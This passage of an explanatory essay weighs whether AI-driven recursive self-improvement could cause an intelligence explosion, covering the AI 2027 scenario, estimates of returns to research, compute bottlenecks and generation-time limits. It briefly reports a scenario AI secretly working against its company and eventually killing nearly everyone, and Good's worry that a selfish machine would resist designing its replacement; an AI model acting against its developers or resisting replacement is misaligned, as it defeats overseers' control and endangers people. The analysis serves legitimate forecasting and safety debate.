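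If the software loop turned out to be too weak, the other two could still add to it. Twice as many robots could build about twice as many new robots and factories, if they had the raw materials. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could increase effective compute by about thirteen orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, better chip technology by six more, and chip production on Earth by another five. A jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has recently taken about three orders of magnitude more effective compute, so software alone might provide about four such jumps. These estimates are rough, and they don't show whether the loops would be strong enough to reach the limits.

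Whether an explosion would be local also depends on which loop drives it. A software explosion could stay largely inside one company, much as Yudkowsky expected. An explosion that needed new chips would fit Hanson's picture much better, because it would involve suppliers in several countries, any of which could sell to competitors or refuse to sell.

### *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others, presenting the restated claim as a detailed story with dates. A fictional American company called OpenBrain deliberately builds AI that is good at AI research, and by early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI's help. In March 2027 the company is running 200,000 copies of a system that matches the best human programmers. Its algorithms then improve only about four times as fast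 as they would with human researchers alone, because programming is just one part of research and experiments still need chips.

By September 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that is better at research than any human, and algorithmic progress is about fifty times as fast. Superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Chinese spies have stolen an earlier model, so the company is afraid to slow down even when it finds signs that its newest AI is working against it. In one of the story's two endings, the company carries on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company goes back to a safer design and people survive, though a very small group ends up with enormous power.

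The scenario is much more specific than anything from the 2008 debate, so it is easier to check. Its most important events are set in 2027, a date the writers considered plausible but not certain. The detail can also make the story seem more likely than it is, since each added step could go differently. It is most useful for showing how recursive self-improvement could happen inside an ordinary company that has to deal with budgets, spies and a limited supply of chips.

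### What remained of the 2008 argument?

The restated claim keeps the feedback loop from 2008 and the idea that AI could eventually do research without waiting for people. It also keeps the possibility that one project could get far ahead, although this now depends on how much software can achieve alone and how long a company can keep its methods secret.

In the restated claim, the "self" is a series of models, each of which helps a laboratory build the next, rather than a single program that rewrites itself. Good's worry that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement therefore applies to this version.

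The restated claim no longer depends on a single great insight, since thousands of small improvements could have the same effect. Its proponents also mostly no longer expect the process to take only days. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites an estimate by Davidson that the most likely result is three years of AI progress in one year, with as many as ten possible. Even in the fast scenario of *AI 2027*, it takes about nine months to get from an AI that matches the best programmers to superintelligence.

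These changes make the claim more believable but weaken the contrast with earlier technologies. If AI took over research in stages, over several years and inside companies that governments can inspect, people would have some time to learn from their mistakes. How much time depends largely on whether the difficulty of finding improvements to AI grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

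## Do diminishing returns stop the loop?

Diminishing returns slow the loop only if they are steep enough. Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, so that an AI twice as efficient does twice as much research. If the next doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much research as the last one, progress slows. If it takes more research, but less than twice as much, progress speeds up even though improvements are getting harder to find. Published estimates for AI software fall on both sides of this threshold, and most of the central estimates are slightly above it.

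### Why improvements might get harder to find

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and set up a brain research institute, made one version of the objection in 2011 with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. Their article for *MIT Technology Review*, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, described a "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a complicated natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to get further. Allen and Greaves thought people would have to understand human thought in great detail before they could write software to match it. Deep learning has mostly got around that requirement, since companies now train capable systems they barely understand. But the brake could still apply to AI research if each generation of systems is harder to improve than the one before.

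François Chollet looked at science as a whole in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, despite better instruments and a huge increase in the number of scientists. Easy discoveries are made first, large fields are hard to coordinate, and newcomers have more and more to learn before they can contribute. AI would largely avoid the need to educate newcomers, because a company can copy a trained system, but it would still face the shortage of easy discoveries.

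In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion needs growth that keeps accelerating for a long time, which is so unusual that we should want strong evidence before believing in it. He thinks most of the evidence is against it. Ideas have become harder to find in many fields, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in ability, for example in chess ratings.

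But whether a linear gain is slow depends on the scale. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, used figures from the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, to estimate that 99 extra rating points are worth about as much as doubling its computing power. A program that gains 99 points every year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in equivalent computing power.

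Some recent versions of the objection have a similar problem. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose nearly fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%. Going from 50% to 66% and from 88% to 92% both remove about a third of the remaining errors, so smaller gains near the top of the exam are weak evidence that researchers are running out of ideas.

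### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best evidence for the objection comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth that research produces with the number of researchers. The density of computer chips had doubled about every two years for decades, but by then each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

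In the working-paper version of their study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. They found that it had fallen by 6.8% a year for chips and by about 5% a year for crop yields, with a similar rate for research on cancer and heart disease. Across the whole US economy, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, and growth continued only because research effort had risen 23-fold.

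Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the paper by Bloom and colleagues, objects that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since 1970, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as much density as the first, and the need for more people is hardly surprising. Bloom and colleagues had deliberately counted percentage gains, and they admitted that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

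Percentage gains are the right measure for a self-improving AI because each doubling of its efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, whatever the starting efficiency. By this measure, the history of chips supports the sceptic less than it seems to. The number of researchers grew 6.8% a year, so an 18-fold rise took about 42 years. Over that period, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times. That makes *r*, the returns to research effort, about 5. Forethought gives similar figures of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the chips used in AI, though it warns that both may be too high.

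Chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but the difficulty grew quite slowly compared with the progress made. If chips could have done the research to improve themselves, the returns would have been more than enough to keep progress accelerating. The US economy is a much better example for the sceptic. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites an *r* of about 0.32, which means that doubling research effort raises productivity by only about 25%. Its own analysis of the same data gives an *r* of about 0.25.

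### Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom on returns

Philosophers and AI theorists tried to make the question precise before anyone estimated *r* for AI. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers noted that Good's argument needs a "proportionality thesis", which says that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its makers can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and its successors can do the same, intelligence grows without limit.

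Chalmers saw that the loop might fail if each gain were smaller than the last. But he thought gains were more likely to grow, because small differences in ability between people can make a large difference to what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is a good reason to think ability matters in a young field, but it doesn't show how much a 10% improvement in ability would help once people like Turing had found the best ideas.

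In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking you get from putting a given amount of thinking into producing better thinkers. He reviewed evidence from human evolution, chess programs and chips, and did not think it pointed to sharply diminishing returns. But he treated the exact shape of the returns curve as an open problem, and wanted each side to write down the curves it considered possible so that people could check them against history.

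In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the matter in one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. People supply most of the effort at first, but after what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself. If effort then rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster still. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows linearly.

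This clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but it is hard to test because intelligence has no natural unit. As the chess example showed, the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, and recalcitrance would seem to rise on the first scale and stay constant on the second.

### When does progress speed up?

Current models avoid this difficulty by measuring efficiency, the amount of useful work an AI does with a given amount of computing power. They borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 to explain economic growth. If *A* is efficiency and *R* is research effort, then

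d*A*/d*t* = δ · *A*^(1−*b*) · *R*^*l*

The left side is how fast efficiency rises, and δ is a constant. The exponent *b* describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. When *b* is above zero, the same research effort produces a smaller percentage gain as *A* grows. The exponent *l* describes how well researchers work in parallel. If *l* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If *l* is lower, some researchers duplicate one another's work.

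While people do the research, *R* depends mainly on how many of them companies hire. If AI takes over all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises and falls with *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R*, dividing both sides by *A* and absorbing any constant into δ gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/*A*) · d*A*/d*t* = δ · *A*^(*l*−*b*)

Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(*l*−*b*), so the next doubling takes 2^(*b*−*l*) times as long as the last. Doublings get shorter if *l* is greater than *b*, or equivalently if *r*, which is *l* divided by *b*, is above 1.

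Suppose *l* is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. The table compares a *b* of 0.8 with a *b* of 1.2.

| | *b* = 0.8, *r* = 1.25 | *b* = 1.2, *r* = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.74 times | 2.30 times |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Third doubling | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
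| First ten doublings together | 70 months | 242 months |
| All later doublings included | About 93 months | No limit |

Both cases have diminishing returns, because each doubling takes more research than the one before. But each doubling also doubles the number of automated researchers. When *b* is 0.8, the research needed rises by 74% and the workforce by 100%, so the next doubling takes less time. When *b* is 1.2, the research needed rises by 130%, so the next doubling takes longer even with the larger workforce.

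On paper, the AI in the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency after about 93 months. No real system can do that, so the equation must fail at some point before then, as Solomonoff said of the infinity in his own equation. In the slowing case, the AI never stops improving. After ten doublings it is 1,024 times as efficient as it was at the start, but this takes about 20 years, compared with about six in the accelerating case.

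The two cases would be hard to tell apart early on. In the table, the first three doublings take 32 months in one case and 42 in the other, a difference that a change in funding or a few good ideas could easily hide.

### Estimates for AI software

In 2024 Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, because its developers record both how much each new version improves and how many tests they run on proposed changes. The program's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests an *r* of 2.4, but this shortcut works only if both have been growing steadily for a long time. Fitting the equation to Stockfish's whole history, including a jump in 2020 when it adopted a neural network, gave about 0.83.

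For the other four, they had much less data. They knew roughly how fast efficiency had grown on average, and they estimated research effort from the number of people publishing on the subject. They started with a wide range of possible values for *r*, from about 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it with effectively one data point for each kind of software.

In March 2025, Forethought built on this work's estimate for computer vision. It argued that the true figure could be up to twice as high because of improvements made after training, and perhaps twice as high again because new systems can do new things. Its best guess was therefore between 1 and 4. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had made these past gains while their computing power was growing rapidly. These adjustments are informed guesses, and they are large enough to determine whether diminishing returns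 stop the loop.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied similar methods to language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. When they instead based the measure on OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing power since late 2022, they got an *r* of just under 1.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate, which concerns how efficiently models run once trained. This matters more for the loop than training efficiency because it determines how many automated researchers a company's chips can support. Tadepalli estimates that this efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year and the research staff at leading AI companies about 1.24 times a year, which works out to about 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of staff.

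| Software | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming (finding the best allocation under constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
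| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision, newer estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill, as listed by Tadepalli |
| Language models, training | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill, as listed by Tadepalli |
| Language models, running | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

Tadepalli also lists a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who put *r* at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimates are mostly above 1, but nearly all the ranges include 1, and the estimate for chess, which has the best data, is below 1. Several of the estimates also rely on the same measurements of progress in computer vision, so they are not independent. The estimates make it hard to argue that diminishing returns rule out an explosion in AI software, but they don't show that one would happen.

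### Many students, one Radford

The growth equation accounts for the number of researchers but not their ability. Tadepalli points out that, taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little because the model is so weak.

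Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion needs high enough returns to both. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks faster and faster, but people still limit how fast the rest get done. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour more thinly.

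The returns to capability look higher, at about 3.45, although the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli derives this estimate from the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which METR, an evaluation organisation, measures as the time a skilled person would need. The calculation makes the big assumption that an AI that can do longer tasks can do a predictable share of the remaining research. An AI might complete a programming task that would take a skilled person a week and still be bad at choosing what to work on.

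Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and returns to both efficiency and capability were high enough for an explosion in 49% of them. Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion, since the data are too poor to estimate one. The 49% figure also doesn't account for the computing power that experiments need. Returns to efficiency were lower than returns to capability in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

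### Why the estimates are so uncertain

The rate at which AI software is improving is uncertain, and the estimates of efficiency growth that Tadepalli combines range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. Dividing each by the same growth in research staff gives an *r* between about 0.1 and 1.4. The 9% estimate leaves out improvements that help large training runs more than small ones, which account for most of the gains in that analysis.

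Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from using a few improvements at larger and larger scales, and that most software progress may come from better data. If so, AI companies have not needed a constant supply of new ideas to keep efficiency rising. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to find other ideas, and nobody knows how many there are. Ho and Whitfill note that an AI might still be able to produce better data, for instance by checking and filtering examples or writing new practice problems.

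Research effort is also hard to measure. Language models use a technique called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so counting only papers about language misses some of the work behind them. Counting only the staff of AI companies misses what those companies learn from universities. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly, so including it would raise their estimates of *r*. If measured effort grew half as fast, the estimates would double.

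A rise in the number of researchers may also be partly a result of progress, as well as a cause of it, because researchers tend to join fields that are advancing rapidly. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this even in chess.

The evidence on falling research productivity has the same weakness. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data on the US economy and found that research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of figures were about as informative as three independent observations for separating the effects of *b* and *l*. They could not rule out that the chosen measure of effort had no influence on productivity. Research presumably does make a difference, but this result is a good reason not to rely heavily on the economy's low *r*.

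An automated laboratory would also operate far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested the equation. Jones wrote it for economies whose research effort grows by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion might multiply research effort many times within a few years. The equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many excellent researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments. If computing power for experiments is treated as a separate input that stays fixed, their simplest correction cuts *r* to about a third of its original value, which puts all their estimates below 1.

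They recommend experiments as a better way to find out. One example is to randomly assign researchers different amounts of computing power and compare the improvements they find. Such experiments could answer some of these questions, but improvements that appear only in the largest training runs would be very expensive to study.

### On either side of the line

Progress could still be fast if *r* is below 1. In Forethought's example, AI software is doubling in efficiency every month when AI takes over all the research. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. An *r* of 0.7 would rule out an explosion, but people might have very little time to prepare for the first few doublings.

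An *r* above 1 could not last forever either. There must be some limit to what software can do on a given set of chips, and at that limit more research achieves nothing. Forethought sees no reason to expect the limit to be just above human ability, since humans are only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. It also expects that training the first AI that can automate AI research will take far more computing power than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave a lot of room for improvement. This makes a low limit unlikely, but *r* could fall below 1 long before AI reached a high limit.

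Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models how diminishing returns might end an explosion. He divides feedback strength (how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research) by difficulty (how quickly further improvements get harder). As with Yudkowsky's *k*, gains build on one another if this ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In one version of the model, difficulty rises from 2 at the start to infinity at the limit of the current approach. If feedback strength stayed at 3, the ratio would start at 1.5 and fall to 1 a third of the way to the limit. A new approach to AI could then move the limit and start the process again.

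Fast progress alone doesn't show that the ratio is above 1. In Burtsev's model, a company can speed up its research by hiring people or buying chips without strengthening the feedback. The ratio can also pass 1 without any obvious change in the pace of progress at first.

Several companies together can have a ratio above 1 even if none of them does separately. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at either one leads to an average of 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. The chain of improvements would die out at either company alone, but across both companies each improvement leads to 1.1 more. If innovations spread as easily as Hanson expected, the whole industry could have an intelligence explosion that no single company could have by itself.

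## Can compute and slow experiments hold the loop back?

Compute and slow experiments can hold the loop back, but nobody knows how soon. AI researchers find out whether a new training method works by training a model with it, which takes chips and time however clever the researchers are. A company with a million automated researchers and no new chips would have far more ideas but no extra computing power to test them. How far the loop could still go without new chips depends on how well the researchers can replace experiments with thinking.

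Researchers can run fewer large experiments by designing each one more carefully, dropping bad ideas before testing them, or trying ideas on a small model first. Sceptics grant this but expect the savings to run out, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

### A hundred times the researchers on the same chips

Economists describe how inputs combine with a formula called a production function. Let *L* be research labour, *K* the computing power for experiments, and *R* the research effort they produce together, which is the *R* in Jones's growth equation. In the Cobb-Douglas version, each input can partly replace the other:

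*R* = *K*^γ · *L*^(1−γ)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much compute matters. Suppose γ is 0.5. If labour grows a hundredfold and compute stays the same, research effort grows tenfold, the square root of 100. Another hundredfold increase in labour would give another tenfold increase in research effort. More labour always helps, but much less than it would if compute grew too.

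A more general version is called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

*R* = [γ · *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. They are substitutes if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, they are complements, like bakers and ovens, and must grow together. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

If σ and γ are both 0.5, the formula simplifies to *R* = 1/(0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*). A hundred times the labour on the same chips gives 1/0.505, or about 1.98 times the research, and even unlimited labour could at most double the original amount.

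A σ below 1 always puts a ceiling on research, but the ceiling can be high. If σ is 0.9 instead of 0.5, a hundred times the labour produces about 7.5 times the research, and no amount of labour can produce more than 512 times. This fits Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which concludes that there is a good chance compute would not slow a software intelligence explosion until its late stages. It argues that thinking can probably replace compute in AI research more easily than one input can replace another in the industries economists usually study.

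Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion would need in each case, once AI can do everything a human researcher does. In terms of *r*, the returns to research effort, their conditions are:

| Labour and compute | Condition for an explosion on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | *r* is above 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ equal to 1) | *r* · (1 − γ) is above 1 |
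| Complements (σ below 1) | Improvements get easier to find as AI gets better |

If γ is 0.5, *r* would have to be above 2. Among the central estimates for software, only the one for logic solvers is that high. The condition for complements, that improvements get easier to find, is even harder to meet. It would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

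But these are conditions for growth that never stops accelerating. If σ is 0.9, a company could fail to meet them and still do several hundred times as much research as before.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If chips can replace people, companies should have responded by spending a larger share of their money on chips, whereas if they need the two in fixed proportions, that share should have fallen.

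The first calculation uses raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58. When pay rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. By this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes, and the need for experiments would not prevent an explosion.

The second calculation counts experiments instead, on the assumption that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that an experiment became more expensive relative to pay, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. Companies still put a growing share of their money into computing, which is what we would expect if they couldn't do without the experiments. This calculation gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves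 nothing without more experiments. Better algorithms wouldn't help either. They make an experiment cheaper, but they also make the leading models more powerful, so a realistic experiment has to grow to match.

So the same data lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need more computing power or more large experiments. The assumption that they need more large experiments seems closer to how companies develop their biggest models, but the data behind it are worse. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute each company used for research, so they took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

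*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different later estimate for the same company and year, with only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute going to final training runs and 90% to experiments. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive.

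The data also come from years when people did nearly all the research. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI would be no better than people at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones. If it were better, a company could learn more from the same chips.

### The weaker of two returns

Even if some tasks always hold up others, an explosion is possible if AI keeps taking over the tasks that cause the delay. Tadepalli shows how. In this model, different research tasks are complements, with a σ of 0.61, so people slow everything down as long as they have to do some of the work. Let *s* be the share of tasks that only people can do. With unlimited AI labour for all the other tasks, research could reach at most

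*s*^(−1/(1−σ))

times what people would achieve alone. If people still have to do 10% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times. If they have to do 1%, it is about 130,000 times. A company doesn't need to automate everything to have an explosion, provided that *s* keeps shrinking fast enough.

Two returns have to be above 1. The returns to capability are the number of times this ceiling doubles when total research effort doubles, and the returns to efficiency are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles for the same increase in effort. In the long run, the lower of the two determines the pace of progress. If the returns were 3.45 for capability and 0.8 for efficiency, progress would eventually slow just as it would if both were 0.8.

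The answer depends mostly on how fast efficiency is really improving. When Tadepalli sorted the simulations by that rate, none of the slowest fifth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

The model leaves out the chips that experiments need, so a company could pass both tests and still have a million automated researchers waiting for experimental results.

### Growth spurts

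Cunningham and colleagues add data and training compute to the list of possible bottlenecks, and explain how a loop could accelerate for a while and then stall. If AI can improve only the part of a training run that uses half the compute, overall efficiency can at most double, just as automating half of a job can at most double its speed. Progress would then stop until AI learned to improve the other half. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

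They think such growth spurts are likely because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others. They expect it to help most with tasks whose results people can check easily, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of a new model. A spurt could also make AI much better at improving algorithms without making it equally good at other work in the economy.

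A shortage of chips is temporary, however, because more capable AI brings in more revenue, which a company can use to buy chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through software, so progress could still stall, though the added chips and data could later restart it.

They also roughly estimated whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more chips or staff. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. For the loop to keep accelerating, each one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up, they estimated that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. This is below the threshold, but it has been rising.

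In a research note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham described the calculation as very loose and a first draft. They did not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and said they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". That is a fair reading, but it doesn't make such an acceleration likely. The uncertainty mostly reflects how little AI companies have published. Nobody outside the companies knows, for example, how much they spend on running AI for research.

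### A loop that always takes three months

Time, like chips, can limit the loop. The growth equations of Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Jones can all reach infinity at a definite date. Ord points out that in these equations every gain feeds back immediately. In reality, an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work, so progress comes in steps. The length of a step is called the generation time.

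Suppose each generation takes three months, roughly the time it takes to train a leading model. The first new system is twice as capable as the original, the second is four times as capable as the first, the third is eight times as capable as the second, and so on. After one year, or four generations, AI is 1,024 times as capable as the original. After two years, it is about 69 billion times as capable. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite on every date, because only four generations fit into a year and each adds a finite amount.

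Suppose the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Any number of generations then fits into six months. Even if each adds only the same small amount of capability, the total passes every finite level within the six months. Yudkowsky's imaginary chip engineers reached infinity for the same reason.

Ord proves that capability can reach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the second generation takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time still has no limit and there is no asymptote. Capability also has to keep growing without limit, but each generation can add less than the one before.

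The fixed generation time rules out an infinite explosion, but someone watching only the doubling time might predict one. In the three-month example, capability doubles eight times during the eighth generation, or about once every eleven days, and the doublings keep getting closer together.

AI might learn to train its successors faster, but Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The result is mathematically solid, but it gives little reassurance, since no one expected infinite intelligence and a 69-billion-fold improvement in two years would still be explosive. It is more useful for showing what to measure. Burtsev finds a similar limit when research is very fast. If feedback is 1.5 times as strong as the growing difficulty of research, a small gain can grow to at most 1.5 times its size in each development cycle. With three-month cycles, that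 limits growth to about fivefold a year, however much research a company fits into each cycle.

Ord notes, however, that an AI could adjust its own weights or rewrite the software around it without waiting for a new model, and some of those changes might take only hours. They would make the loop much faster if they could improve AI as much as training a new model does.

### Lossy self-improvement

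The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives a more practical version of the objection in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He agrees that AI is now central to building AI and expects rapid progress from it. But he thinks an explosion needs a closed loop in which each model brings bigger gains than the last, with no loss of efficiency along the way. He expects friction to prevent this, and progress to look closer to a straight line than to an exponential curve in hindsight.

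Part of the friction comes from how narrow the automated work is. AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a set of test data, but users may not find the resulting model any more useful. The best researchers make many improvements work together. Lambert thinks more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about software that automatically searched for better model designs, but that software never changed his job.

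Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. A researcher gains a lot by using three or four agents. Some can keep thirty or forty busy every day, but few could think of three or four hundred useful tasks. The agents are also copies of similar models, so they tend to try similar things. In the growth equation, this would mean a low value of *l*, the exponent for how well researchers work in parallel. Finally, a company's leaders decide who gets the chips, and Lambert doubts they would leave billions of dollars' worth of computing power entirely to AI.

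The point about duplicated work is the strongest of these, because it would still apply if AI did all the research. Thinking up hundreds of tasks is hard partly because of the limits of human managers, which an AI manager might not share. Lambert predicts that AI will soon have the same problem, but this is a guess. A company afraid of losing a race might well give AI the chips.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

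Until the autumn of 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains that he now expects it by 2030, largely because of what AI has done in mathematics. It has solved hundreds of important open problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, without being able to ask deep questions of its own. Patel thinks this problem-solving ability will matter even more in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want to know what works.

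He adds an example from Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, since others had already seen how useful its central idea was. If so, the field had too few people connecting ideas, and AI could help do that work. But it is much easier to see which ideas belong together after somebody has combined them.

One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that AI can only improve towards a goal that somebody has defined, and that most of the work is defining goals it can't cheat on. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argues that improvements tend to spread, as the Transformer did from translation to images.

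Wu had also objected that Patel had not addressed the problem of data. He paid for a study of progress since 2019 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated artificial examples. Patel thinks AI could learn to do both.

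These replies address Lambert's worry about narrow goals better than the shortage of compute. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but testing a training method requires training a model. Patel's study alone used perhaps as much as $100,000 of computing. That is very little for a large AI company, so many useful questions may be cheap to test. But we still can't infer from success in mathematics how fast AI would progress when the important tests are expensive.

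Ege Erdil, who worked on the early estimates of *r* and is now at Google DeepMind, has long emphasised compute. In a 2025 podcast episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that over the previous ten years AI had gone from playing games to using language and writing code while computing power grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude. This makes it risky to assume that AI could progress similarly on a fixed stock of chips. But it doesn't rule that out, because algorithms were improving at the same time and nobody has tried holding the chips constant.

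Erdil discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* in a November 2026 conversation, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave no more than a 10% to 20% chance that, over the next three years, better AI would use the same chips and roughly the same real-world data so much more efficiently that ten years of progress might take six months. He thought the evidence was too weak to justify a higher estimate.

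Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate a lot after that, though he admitted some uncertainty, and he expected weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly. His argument starts from the point where AI can do the research, so it depends on there being enough compute for the experiments, which Erdil doubts.

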